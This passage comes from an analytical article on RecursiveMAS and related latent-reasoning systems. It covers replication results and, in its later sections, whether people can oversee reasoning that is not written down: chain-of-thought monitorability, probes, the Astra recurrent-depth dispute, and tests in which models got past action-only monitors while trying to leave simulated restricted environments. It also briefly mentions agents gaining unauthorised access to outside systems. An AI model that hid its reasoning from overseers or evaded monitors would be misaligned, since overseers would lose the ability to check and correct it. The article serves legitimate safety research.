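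Suppose a system answers this question correctly 80% of the time, however many rounds it runs. The probability of one wrong answer followed by two right ones would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 13%. A researcher looking for examples in a benchmark of 100 equally difficult questions would find about 13 in which extra rounds appeared to fix a mistake. Repeating the question many times at each number of rounds would show whether extra rounds raise the chance of getting 7.

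The example also gives no reason to prefer latent thoughts to text, because the text-based team got 7 as well. Its planner had written that the answer equals the number of divisors of 24 greater than 1, and anyone reading the plan could have checked that claim.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

What the study lacks is a count, over all the questions, of how often extra rounds turn a wrong answer into a right one and how often they do the reverse. Let $a$ be the accuracy with one round, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the extra rounds correct, and $s$ the share of right answers that they spoil. Then

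$$\text{change in accuracy} = c(1-a) - sa$$

On MATH500, the larger system scored 86.3% with one round and gained 1.9 points with extra rounds, or about 10 problems out of 500. If the extra rounds turned no right answers wrong, they corrected 14% of the wrong ones. If they turned 5% of the right answers wrong, they must have corrected 45% of the wrong ones, or about 31 corrections against 22 new mistakes. The published accuracy fits both cases. Stopping early would only save time if there were no new mistakes, but if there were many, a way of recognising when to stop could improve accuracy more than a better link would.

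Such a count would need a baseline, because two one-round runs also disagree on some questions by chance. It would also need to use the same links throughout, because otherwise improvements could come from better training rather than correction.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, did a count of this kind for models that reason in text, which often reach a solution and then try others before giving a final answer. They compared the first solution with the later ones for five models on AIME2025 and GPQA-Diamond. For every model on both benchmarks, more cases went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Excluding cases where the first and later solutions were both right, 13.0% to 21.2% went from right to wrong and only 0.9% to 7.1% from wrong to right.

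By these figures, the later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of wrong first solutions, and at most 4% on GPQA-Diamond. The share of right answers they made wrong can't be calculated, because the cases that stayed right are missing.

On GPQA-Diamond, the larger RecursiveMAS system went from 63.1% to 66.2%. If the extra rounds produced that gain, they must have corrected at least 8% of the wrong answers, even if they turned no right answers wrong. That is more than twice the best rate that Jiang and colleagues' figures imply on the same benchmark. Revisiting in latent space may be much more effective than writing out another solution, because the links are trained specifically to make the later rounds useful. But it seems at least as likely that part of the gain comes from better links and would appear without any revisiting. The comparison is rough, since Jiang and colleagues studied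 one model continuing its own text, and a team of different models may be better at catching mistakes.

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts that pointed out an early error and recorded how Qwen3-8B responded. While the model was still working on its first solution, it corrected the error 67.1% of the time. In later solutions, 64.2% of its responses were what the researchers call fake corrections, which change the wording but continue with the same faulty logic, and in another 31.1% it refused to correct the error. Readers can detect a fake correction in text by following the argument, but they can't do this for RecursiveMAS's early rounds, which produce no text.

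### When another look helps

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) offers a theory of why another attempt sometimes works. It treats a solution as a sequence of steps. After each failed attempt, the model identifies one step as wrong, which makes that step less likely in later attempts. How much this helps depends on where that step lies.

If the model can find the first wrong step, it rules out every solution that begins the same way. The number of attempts it needs then grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas independent attempts can require exponentially many. If it can find errors only in the second half of the solution, earlier mistakes remain. For a 20-step problem, the chance of a correct first step could stay the same through a thousand failed attempts. On the ticket problem, a planner that adds 6 and 7 instead of multiplying them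 gets a price of 13 euros, and repeatedly checking the subtraction 50 − 13 = 37 won't reveal the mistake.

A further attempt can also lower the chance of a correct solution. Wolf and colleagues prove that this happens if the model marks a wrong step as promising and makes that step more likely.

Wolf and colleagues tested these ideas on AIME2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the same model that serves as the mathematics specialist in RecursiveMAS's mixture arrangement. They cut off its written reasoning about every thousand tokens and had it finish from each point many times to estimate its chance of success there. Most self-corrections changed that chance very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. These measurements come from reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so they probably make self-correction look better than it is overall. In the unsuccessful cases, the chance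 of success fluctuated but stayed low. They also found that many failures involved loops, in which the model returned to steps it had already found to be wrong.

RecursiveMAS has one advantage under this theory, because each round begins again with the planner, which can change the first step. However, the planner receives no signal that a particular step was wrong. The solver's vectors may make it less likely to repeat a bad approach, or more likely, which is the harmful case in the theory. Training should favour vectors that help on average, but the right response differs from question to question.

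The theory also assumes that the search ends as soon as the model finds a correct solution. But a three-round run of RecursiveMAS continues for two more rounds even if the solution is correct after the first, and those rounds could make it wrong.

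## Later studies that rebuild or extend the system

In September 2026, Seddik and Fard of the University of British Columbia published a study that rebuilt RecursiveMAS's planner-critic-solver loop and tested its training signal. They used the original models in both sizes and training data released by Zou and colleagues, which covers mathematics, medicine and science. They kept the language models and inner links frozen and trained new outer links, first on the answer alone, as in the original, and then with extra goals for the latent thoughts.

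### What answer-only training leaves out

Seddik and Fard describe four faults that a latent thought can have when training rewards only the correct answer.

An agent's vectors can lose information that a written message would carry. On the ticket problem, the critic would write that the solver should report the change and not the price, but its vectors might convey only the multiplication. The solver answered more accurately when Seddik and Fard gave it a correct plan as text than when it received answer-only thoughts. Much of an agent's knowledge can also fail to reach the team's answer. In the smaller system, the planner, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 46.2% on the medical benchmark MedQA by itself, but the rebuilt team scored 28.9%. Text might not have helped, since the original text loop scored 29.0%. The solver specialises in mathematics and scored 28.4% alone, so it may be unable to use medical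 knowledge whether it arrives as text or vectors.

A thought can also carry irrelevant content. Seddik and Fard decoded the vectors into words from the receiving model's vocabulary. With answer-only training, more of the words came from the sender's prompt and fewer came from its plan than with the added goals. A vector that repeats "7 euros each" adds nothing for a critic that already has the question.

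Different questions can produce nearly identical thoughts. Seddik and Fard projected the thoughts for 200 training questions into two dimensions and inspected the tightest cluster. Its six thoughts spanned 2.8% of the projection's width, and the questions behind them included a sum of trigonometric terms, a problem about light passing through a prism and one about a particle in quantum mechanics. The tightest cluster is an extreme case, but the questions within clusters generally had little more in common than randomly chosen ones.

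They also offer a proof that such collisions limit accuracy. If two questions with different answers produce the same thought, the receiver must split its probability between the answers, so it gives the correct one at most 50% on average, and its average loss is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But the proof assumes that the receiver's answer depends only on the thought. In this system every agent also reads the question, so a solver that receives the same vectors twice can still tell a question about a prism from one about a quantum particle. The clusters suggest that the thoughts carry little information about the question, but they don't show that the solver has to guess.

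The fourth fault is missing uncertainty. A planner might rate two methods almost equally, but the written plan used in training records only one. Answer-only training doesn't require the vectors to convey how close the choice was, although conveying such uncertainty is one of the main things vectors could do better than text.

### Four goals for a latent thought

Seddik and Fard turn each fault into an extra loss. Their method, REST ("representation-supervised thoughts"), adds one of these losses, multiplied by a weight, to the answer loss at every handover during training. The models and the way they answer questions stay the same.

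The goal that counters lost information is causality. The receiver should predict the same continuation from the vectors as it would from the sender's text:

$$\text{causality loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a reference text that the receiver should produce. $P_t$ holds the probabilities that the receiver gives to each possible token at position $t$ after reading the sender's text, and $Q_t$ holds those it gives after receiving the vectors instead. In both cases it also sees the reference text up to that position. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $Q_t$ is from $P_t$, and is 0 when they agree. Suppose that after reading the plan the solver would give "8" a probability of 90% and "42" a probability of 10%, but with the vectors it gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence at that token is

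$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.23$$

Small differences add up over a long answer. If the vectors raise the answer loss by 0.01 per token, a 300-token solution becomes $e^{-3}$, or 5%, as probable as with text. Accuracy may fall much less, because this ratio applies to only one exact wording of the solution.

Causality's training loss also limits how much the vectors can improve on text. If this loss fell to zero, the receiver would treat the vectors exactly like the written plan, so their only advantage would be speed.

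Minimality counters irrelevant content by rewarding a thought from which the receiver can reconstruct the sender's output and penalising one that helps it reconstruct the sender's prompt. Separability pushes each thought away from those of the 64 preceding training examples. Stability requires that a small added network can read the sender's average uncertainty from the thought. That average is a single number, so it can show that the planner was unsure but not which methods it was considering. Seddik and Fard describe it as an approximation that takes little compute.

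### How much the added goals help

Across seven benchmarks, the added goals raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points in the teams and 3.3 points in a single-model version. The largest gain, 7.5 points, came from combining causality and minimality in the larger team. The solver wrote 15.4% more tokens on average and gave a final answer in the required box on 95% of questions, compared with 73% after answer-only training, so some of the gain probably comes from finishing answers that would otherwise have been cut off or left without a conclusion.

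These averages use one round for the smaller systems and three for the larger ones. The number of rounds greatly affects the scores, as the full results for the larger models show. Each figure below is an average over six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. Qwen3.5-4B, the solver, averages 72.9% when it answers alone in text.

| Training of the outer links | Team, one round | Team, three rounds | Single model, one round | Single model, three rounds |
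|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 72.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
| With causality | 72.9 | 71.0 | 68.3 | 71.0 |
| With minimality | 75.4 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.6 |
| With separability | 60.6 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| With stability | 54.4 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| With causality and minimality | 74.8 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| With all four | 70.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 67.6 |

The 7.5-point gain is from 66.5% to 74.0%, both with three rounds. Answer-only training already reached 72.2% with one round, so most of the gain recovers accuracy lost by adding rounds. In the larger team with one round, the six variants with added goals averaged 4.1 points below answer-only training because the separability and stability goals did so badly.

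Minimality is the most convincing of the four. With one round, it improved the larger team by 1.2 to 3.1 points at every weight tested, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing a particular weight. Its best result was 2.4 points above the solver alone.

The poor results for separability also cast doubt on the idea that near-identical thoughts are a major cause of wrong answers. At its highest weight, separability spread the six thoughts of the tightest cluster from 2.8% to 56.4% of the projection's width, but the larger team scored 6.3 points lower with one round. A link can meet the separability goal by making thoughts differ in ways that don't help the next agent. Thoughts may also collapse because they contain little information, and pushing them apart would not add what is missing.

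Seddik and Fard also compared REST with CODI and SIM-CoT, two existing methods that train latent thoughts to match written reasoning. In the smaller team, CODI gained 3.3 points and SIM-CoT gained 3.2, close to the 3.8 from the causality goal. In the larger team with one round, CODI gained 0.1 and SIM-CoT lost 4.4, while the minimality goal gained 3.1. Almost any direct supervision of the thoughts seems to help the smaller models, and the choice of goal seems to matter more for the larger ones.

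### Whether the original results were replicated

The answer-only version is the closest thing to an independent replication of RecursiveMAS. This table sets its average accuracy beside the original's.

| System | Original, one round | Rebuilt, one round | Original, three rounds | Rebuilt, three rounds | Solver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 66.5 | 72.9 |
| Smaller | 36.6 | 32.9 | 38.9 | 32.5 | 36.2 |

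Seddik and Fard reproduced the larger system's accuracy with one round but not its gain from extra rounds. Going from one round to three raised the original's accuracy by 3.1 points but lowered theirs by 5.8. More than three-quarters of that drop comes from one contest, AIME2026, where accuracy fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. They note that results on the AIME contests vary most between training runs. But excluding both AIME contests, the rebuilt system still lost 2.8 points, whereas the original gained 2.2.

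The smaller system scored lower than the original with one round and with three. In the Huawei team's separate rerun, the three-round scores on MATH500 and MBPP+ were within two points of the 70.9% and 30.3% that Seddik and Fard got, while the original scores were five to seven points higher. The agreement between the two teams' scores suggests that the original results depend on training details that are hard to reproduce from the released materials.

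The rebuilt system differs from the original. It took 32 latent steps per turn, while accuracy in the original levelled off at around 80. It also used one training set for every test, while the original used separate data for programming. The difference in training data could explain the lower programming scores, but not the fall on science questions.

The shorter turns are also a doubtful explanation for the three-round result. Seddik and Fard varied the number of latent steps in the larger team with one round. With answer-only training, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench fell as the number of steps grew, the opposite of what the original experiment found. They ran each setting only once, so the disagreement is uncertain, but their test gives no reason to expect that longer turns would have improved the three-round result.

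The solver alone averages 72.9%, slightly more than the one-round team in both studies, which also casts some doubt on the original claim. The rebuilt larger team clearly beats the solver only on MATH500, where it scores 87.7% against 79.1%. In the smaller system, the planner alone averages 41.3%, more than the 38.9% that Zou and colleagues reported for the full team with three rounds.

On this evidence, the published benefit of repeated rounds has not been replicated. The benefit could still be real for links trained exactly as in the original, since the rerun used fewer latent steps and different data, which could explain the failure. But the three variants that scored highest with one round in the rebuilt team (minimality, causality and the two combined) all scored lower with three. The highest average in the table comes from a one-round team, in which the last agent sends nothing back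 to the first.

### One model and its own earlier thoughts

Seddik and Fard's single-model version comes closest to an agent that revisits its own reasoning. The solver reads the question and takes its latent steps, which produce vectors. The inner link and an outer link convert these into inputs, and the solver starts again with the question and its own vectors in the prompt. If there is only one round, it then writes the answer. Each additional round repeats the second pass with the latest vectors.

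On the ticket problem, the model would first compute vectors that might represent the price of 42 euros. On the second pass, it could use them to subtract the price from 50, or it could work from the question alone. As in the team of agents, no step checks the vectors between passes.

With answer-only training, feeding the model's thoughts back to it made it less accurate. The larger solver averaged 72.9% alone, 70.0% with one round and 66.1% with three. The added goals reversed the effect of extra rounds in some cases. Between one round and three, accuracy rose by 2.7 points with causality, 2.3 with minimality and 4.0 with stability. This is some evidence that a model can learn to benefit from revisiting its own latent thoughts. Still, no version beat the same model answering once in text, and the best reached 72.6%.

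The answers themselves suggest why. Asked for the quotient when $x^6 - 3$ is divided by $x + 1$, the model with answer-only thoughts began a long division, rewrote the whole layout at each step and ran out of tokens. With the added goals, it used a shorter method and found

$$x^5 - x^4 + x^3 - x^2 + x - 1$$

Seddik and Fard also measured repetition in answers that the added training goals had shortened by at least 200 tokens. On MedQA, repeated passages made up 51.5% of the text with answer-only training and 8.9% with the added goals. Poorly trained thoughts can evidently disrupt the solver's writing, and better training helps partly by preventing this.

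The single-model version also helps show what the other agents contribute. With minimality and one round, the team scored 75.4% and the single model 70.3%. With three rounds, the gap shrank to 0.8 points. Most of the one-round advantage came from MATH500, GPQA-Diamond and the AIME contests, so a planner and critic from other model families may help the solver with mathematics and science in ways its own thoughts don't.

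### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

Jiaru Zou, who led the RecursiveMAS project, also led *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, October 2026). This study trains a single model, whereas RecursiveMAS uses a team of models and leaves them frozen. The new system, HybridAgent, switches between latent thoughts and written text while it works on a problem.

The model writes text until it produces a special marker, which switches it to latent mode. In this mode, a link with the same formula as the inner RecursiveLink feeds the model's hidden states back as inputs. The model leaves latent mode when the link's output is closer in direction to the embedding of a closing marker than to that of any other token. The model therefore determines how many latent steps it takes, whereas RecursiveMAS uses a fixed number.

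HybridAgent switches back to text when it needs to write a request to search the web or run a Python program. It keeps the internal vectors from its earlier reasoning in memory and adds the tool's result to them. It can then reason about the result in latent space before making another request, which the reflector in RecursiveMAS couldn't do.

Training starts with 54,000 worked examples in which some reasoning steps are assigned to latent mode. The model learns the format from text, and the link learns to turn hidden states into the embeddings of the words they replace. The link's loss accounts for both the direction and the length of the vectors, while the original inner loss ignored length. Next, the model trains on latent thoughts its own link produced. This addresses the gap between training and use that Seddik and Fard pointed out in RecursiveMAS.

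Training a 14-billion-parameter model with its own thoughts, as well as training the link, raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 73.8% to 84.2%. Ordinary training on text gave 83.8%. The result supports Hao's suspicion that models need training in latent reasoning to do it well, and suggests that keeping the models frozen may limit RecursiveMAS's performance. The evidence is indirect because HybridAgent starts from models without instruction training and doesn't use a team of agents.

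A final stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The reward covers correct answers, proper formatting and tool use. The method needs the probability of each choice, but the model doesn't choose latent thoughts from a list of options, so Zou, Qi and colleagues calculate probabilities only for the written tokens. They replay the recorded latent vectors unchanged while updating the model. The reward therefore affects later thoughts only through changes to the model as a whole, and provides no information about how a particular vector should have differed.

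They tested models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on 11 benchmarks and report an average improvement of 10.4%, with 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens and answers 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. The accuracy gains are mostly in search. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 49.5% on WebWalker, a test of finding information on websites, compared with 40.5% for the best text-trained version. On MATH500 it scored 88.2% compared with 87.4%, and on the two AIME contests it led by 1.2 and 2.5 points. Its mathematics scores typically varied by 3.1 points between runs, so those leads are weak evidence of an improvement.

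The token savings are also partly due to latent steps not being counted as tokens. On a set of 560 mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 284 tokens and took 183 latent steps, while its text-trained counterpart wrote 497 tokens. The model wrote 43% less text, but its total of tokens and latent steps was only 6% lower. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the total was 21% lower.

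Zou, Qi and colleagues make latent thoughts readable by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest in direction. Observers can compare the resulting rough text with the written steps around it. The method works largely because training pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of actual words.

They also tested whether the model could reason from those nearest tokens instead of the vectors. Accuracy on MATH500 fell only from 88.2% to 87.2% for the larger model and from 84.6% to 82.6% for the middle one. The readable tokens therefore keep most of the information the model uses, but this also weakens the argument that latent thoughts are valuable because they hold far more information than words.

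### Swapping one question's thoughts for another's

Researchers also tested HybridAgent by replacing its latent thoughts for one question with those for another, a kind of test that RecursiveMAS lacks. On MATH500, this cut the larger model's accuracy from 88.2% to 48.6%. Strong random noise reduced it only to 70.2%, and shuffling the vectors within each block reduced it to 76.4%. These drops show that the model uses both the question-specific information in the vectors and their order.

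The drop overstates how much the right thoughts help, because reasoning from another question can mislead a model that would have managed without any. When Zou, Qi and colleagues blocked latent mode and made the model reason only in text, it scored 78.8%. That score understates how well text reasoning can work, because the model had learned to depend on latent mode, and the text-trained version reached 87.4%.

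Similar tests on the untrained LatentMAS are less favourable. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) changed the content passed between agents. On tasks that the receiving agent could solve unaided, it detected no benefit from content specific to the question. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) found that the value of such content varies widely between models and tasks, and that helpful and harmful effects can cancel out in the overall score. In *The Last Mile to the Real World* (2026), LatentMAS was the strongest of the existing methods with one 32-billion-parameter model, but scored 10.1 points below a single agent with a 70-billion-parameter model.

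RecursiveMAS falls between these systems because it trains the links but keeps the models frozen. A high team score doesn't show which system it resembles more. The near-identical thoughts that Seddik and Fard found make it more plausible that RecursiveMAS's vectors mostly steer the next agent in a general way.

### What repeated passes do inside a looped model

RecursiveMAS takes its central analogy from looped language models, which are easier to examine because they run the same layers on every pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the internal vectors of four such models. In three of them, the vectors soon settled into a cycle in which each layer produced nearly the same output on every pass, though outputs differed between layers. In the fourth, Ouro, the vectors kept drifting.

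Within a pass, the layers mostly behave like those of an ordinary model. Early layers tend to combine information from different positions in the text, middle layers build a useful representation of it, and later layers refine the prediction of the next token. The next pass repeats these stages, starting from the previous pass's output. A loop is therefore more like continuing to work on a partial result than checking a finished solution.

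Whether the vectors settle depends largely on whether the model receives the original input again on every pass. A simplified version of the update shows why:

$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t + e$$

Here $x_t$ is the state after pass $t$, $e$ is the input and $\rho$ is the share of the old state that carries over. Starting from 0 with $e = 1$ and $\rho = 0.25$, the state goes 1, 1.25, 1.31 and settles at 1.33. With $\rho = 1$, it goes 1, 2, 3 and keeps growing. Blayney and colleagues trained small models with different values of $\rho$, using at most 16 passes. With $\rho = 0.25$, predictions stayed about as good when the model ran for up to 128 passes. With $\rho = 1$, they got worse beyond the range used in training.

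A settled state may be wrong. If a model has misread the 50-euro note as a 20-euro note, further passes may preserve the mistake. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it.

Later passes through a looped model also tend to leave its output unchanged. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models and recorded when the most probable next token stopped changing. In six of them, this happened on the first pass for 76% to 89% of the tokens in an answer. Later passes mostly made the model more confident in the same token. The most probable token didn't change noticeably more often on harder mathematics problems.

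Many tokens in an answer are easy to predict, so a model can settle most of them early and still make a few important corrections later. One model, Huginn, did decide gradually, fixing only 33% of its tokens on the first pass and taking 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%. But when Olszowiec and colleagues ran the smaller Ouro model for six passes instead of the four used in training, its accuracy at predicting the next token of a mathematics problem fell from 60.5% to 58.0%.

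RecursiveMAS resembles the looped models that settle, because it gives every agent the question again in each round. But its agents are separate models joined by trained links, so it may not behave the same way. Measuring how much the solver's vectors change from one round to the next would show whether they settle or drift. A fourth or fifth round would probably add little if they settle, but could undo correct work from earlier rounds if they drift.

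## Whether people can oversee reasoning that is not written down

The text-based team left a complete record of its work on the $2^{24}$ problem. In their appendix, Zou and colleagues print the planner's plan and the critic's version of it, which counts all the divisors of 24 and subtracts 1. For problems that RecursiveMAS solves, the appendix examples show only the agents' names joined by arrows for the early rounds, and then the text the last agent wrote in the final round.

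One of these examples is a medical question about a mechanic with shortness of breath, wheezing and contracted pupils. RecursiveMAS correctly chose the treatment for organophosphate poisoning, which certain pesticides cause. But the solver's explanation also lists dizziness, which the question doesn't mention, and calls the patient short of oxygen although his saturation is 97%. With the text loop, a reader could search the plan and the critique to see which agent introduced the dizziness. In RecursiveMAS, the dizziness could have come from the planner's vectors, the critic's vectors or the solver's own writing, and the output doesn't show which.

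The paper doesn't discuss oversight, monitoring or safety. It treats the agents' written messages as something that uses up time and tokens. Yet without the solver's written working, Zou and colleagues could not have diagnosed the wrong answer of 6, and readers could not correct their diagnosis.

### Why people read a model's reasoning

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The argument that latent reasoning threatens monitorability has three premises: written reasoning sometimes reveals mistakes or bad intentions, latent reasoning removes that record, and other methods can't yet replace it.

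Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a system reasons in human language, overseers can look for signs that it intends to misbehave. They also warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make it unworkable. *Monitoring Monitorability* later reported that monitors given the chain of thought did better than those given only a model's actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor.

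The main objection is that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. On the ticket problem, a model could settle on 8 in a single pass and then write "6 × 7 = 42" because solutions usually look like that. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

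Incomplete written reasoning can still be useful, and training may make it more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries more information about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three.

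The objection is also weaker for a team that communicates in text. A single model can reach its answer through internal steps that its chain of thought leaves out. In the text loop, however, the critic receives only the question, its instructions and the planner's words. The plan may misstate why the planner chose a method, but people can read everything the planner passes to the critic. RecursiveMAS lacks this property, which is a bigger loss than an imperfect chain of thought would be.

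### What remains after a latent round

Latent reasoning can still be recorded, since whoever runs RecursiveMAS can save every vector that the agents exchange. The eight latent turns produce 640 vectors per question. Each vector holds about 2,560 numbers at two bytes per number, so the full set takes up about 3.3 megabytes. An investigator could rerun the system from any saved handover, or change the vectors and see how the answer is affected.

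The vectors that carry latent thoughts are hard to read. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that the individual entries of such vectors have no straightforward meaning for people. The first stage of RecursiveMAS's training pulls latent thoughts towards the embeddings of written words, which should make them easier to read. Seddik and Fard recovered rough words from similar vectors, as did the HybridAgent study. But a string of the words nearest to each vector is much harder to check than a plan written in sentences.

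The solver's written solution is also part of the record. The larger system scored only 3.5 points lower on MATH500 when it took no latent steps, so the solver can probably manage most of these problems without the other agents' vectors. Its written solutions to those problems may be fair accounts of the reasoning. They are most likely to be incomplete on the few problems where the vectors changed the answer, and a reader can't tell which problems those are.

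### Other ways to oversee a system

For many tasks, people can check the result instead of the reasoning. They can do the ticket sum themselves or run a program on test cases. Most of the benchmarks in the April paper are of this kind, so losing the plans matters little for them. It matters more for a medical recommendation or a long research task, where checking the result may take as much expertise as producing it.

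Monitors can also watch what a system does, such as the searches and programs that RecursiveMAS's tool-caller runs, or examine a model's internal activity. One tool for examining internal activity is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular kind of content in the model's vectors. RecursiveMAS would suit probes fairly well, because everything one agent passes to the next goes through a known set of vectors. But a probe detects only what it was trained to detect, while someone reading a written plan can notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for.

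According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The institute's tests also suggest that monitoring actions alone is becoming less reliable. When researchers told models to try to leave simulated restricted environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions than earlier models did. Because the models were told to try, the tests show what they can do, not how they usually behave. But if a whole team of agents reasoned in latent space, an overseer would have little more than their actions to monitor.

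Oversight also includes finding out what happened after something has gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) cite incidents that year in which AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, and argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability. When a team of models is involved, investigators must also work out which model was at fault. If a text-based team gives harmful advice, they can compare the plan, the critique and the answer. With RecursiveMAS, they would have to find the source by experiment.

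### Three designs with different effects

Public debate about "latent reasoning" often runs together designs that leave people with different things to read.

| Design | Examples | What people can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Extra passes inside one model | LoopLM, reportedly Astra | The model's chain of thought, though more work may happen before each token |
| Latent thoughts in place of written ones | Coconut, HybridAgent | Text written between or after the latent steps |
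| Latent messages between models | LatentMAS, RecursiveMAS | The last agent's text and any tool use |

In RecursiveMAS, agents both think and send messages to each other in latent space. Despite its name, the system doesn't loop the layers of any model. A looped model that writes a long chain of thought may therefore be easier to oversee than RecursiveMAS, even though both do computation that they don't write down.

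### Astra and the dispute over recurrent depth

The same question about oversight applies to OpenAI's Astra, a leading commercial model. In September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a term for the repeated layers of looped models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which reproduces part of TechCrunch's coverage, says that Astra's use of the technique appears limited.

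Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were more worried about what might follow. Its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said he didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence until monitoring the chain of thought stopped working. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, feared that models would progress to reasoning almost entirely in latent space. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom among AI companies. He later wrote in *Astra is hard to monitor* that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal.

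OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving chain-of-thought monitoring was a core goal of the company's research. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting. Pachocki and researchers from Redwood were among the roughly forty people who wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The two sides agree that readable reasoning is valuable but differ on how much recurrence a developer can add before losing it, and the public evidence doesn't settle that.

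There is good evidence that Astra can do more reasoning without writing it down than earlier models could. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (ifeng Tech), citing the UK institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. The Stack reports that the institute's independent review, published with Astra's documentation, found the model's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessors.

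The jump from 6 minutes to 40 may not be due to recurrent depth alone, because Astra differs from earlier models in other ways, including how well it learned to predict text.

### What makes models harder to monitor

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues tried to separate such causes by measuring how well models solve problems without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Both measures are indirect, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out when given the chance, and a model that can leave something out when asked may never do so otherwise.

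Models became better at silent reasoning as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $t$ in a text of $n$ tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lowering perplexity is a basic aim of training, so this route to silent reasoning comes with ordinary progress. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiled further evidence for the link with perplexity and called on leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

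Wang, Low and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase models' control over their chain of thought. This weakens the reassurance OpenAI gave in March 2026, when it reported that this control decreased when models reasoned for longer or had additional training after pretraining, and judged it unlikely to be a major risk at the time. By December, the UK institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when asked, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

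The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

### Which findings apply to RecursiveMAS

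None of these studies tested RecursiveMAS or any other team of agents that exchanges vectors. The findings about control over a chain of thought apply at most to the text that the last agent writes, since the planner and critic write nothing. OpenAI's results on reinforcement learning don't transfer directly, because Zou and colleagues don't use it and keep their language models frozen.

The link between better prediction and silent reasoning probably matters. The first step toward a stronger RecursiveMAS would be to replace its small agents with better models. Those models could presumably do more in each latent step, so the share of the work that people can't read might grow as the system became more useful. Longer chains of thought have also been found easier to monitor, and on MATH500, three rounds of RecursiveMAS produced only about a fifth as much text as the text loop. This suggests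 that RecursiveMAS is harder to monitor, though the finding comes from models that write all their reasoning.

The published system gives little cause for alarm because its models are small, answer exam-style questions, and in most arrangements can't act on anything outside the conversation. They are more likely to make a mistake that goes unnoticed than to hide a plan. Greenblatt's concern would apply to a much more capable team of models built the same way, with access to tools and long tasks.

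### Training a model to explain its latent thoughts

Researchers have tried to make latent reasoning readable while keeping its efficiency. One system, Heima, trains a separate model as a translator. The later *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method called Self-Explainable Latent Reasoning (SELR), which trains one model both to reason in latent thoughts and to put those thoughts into words.

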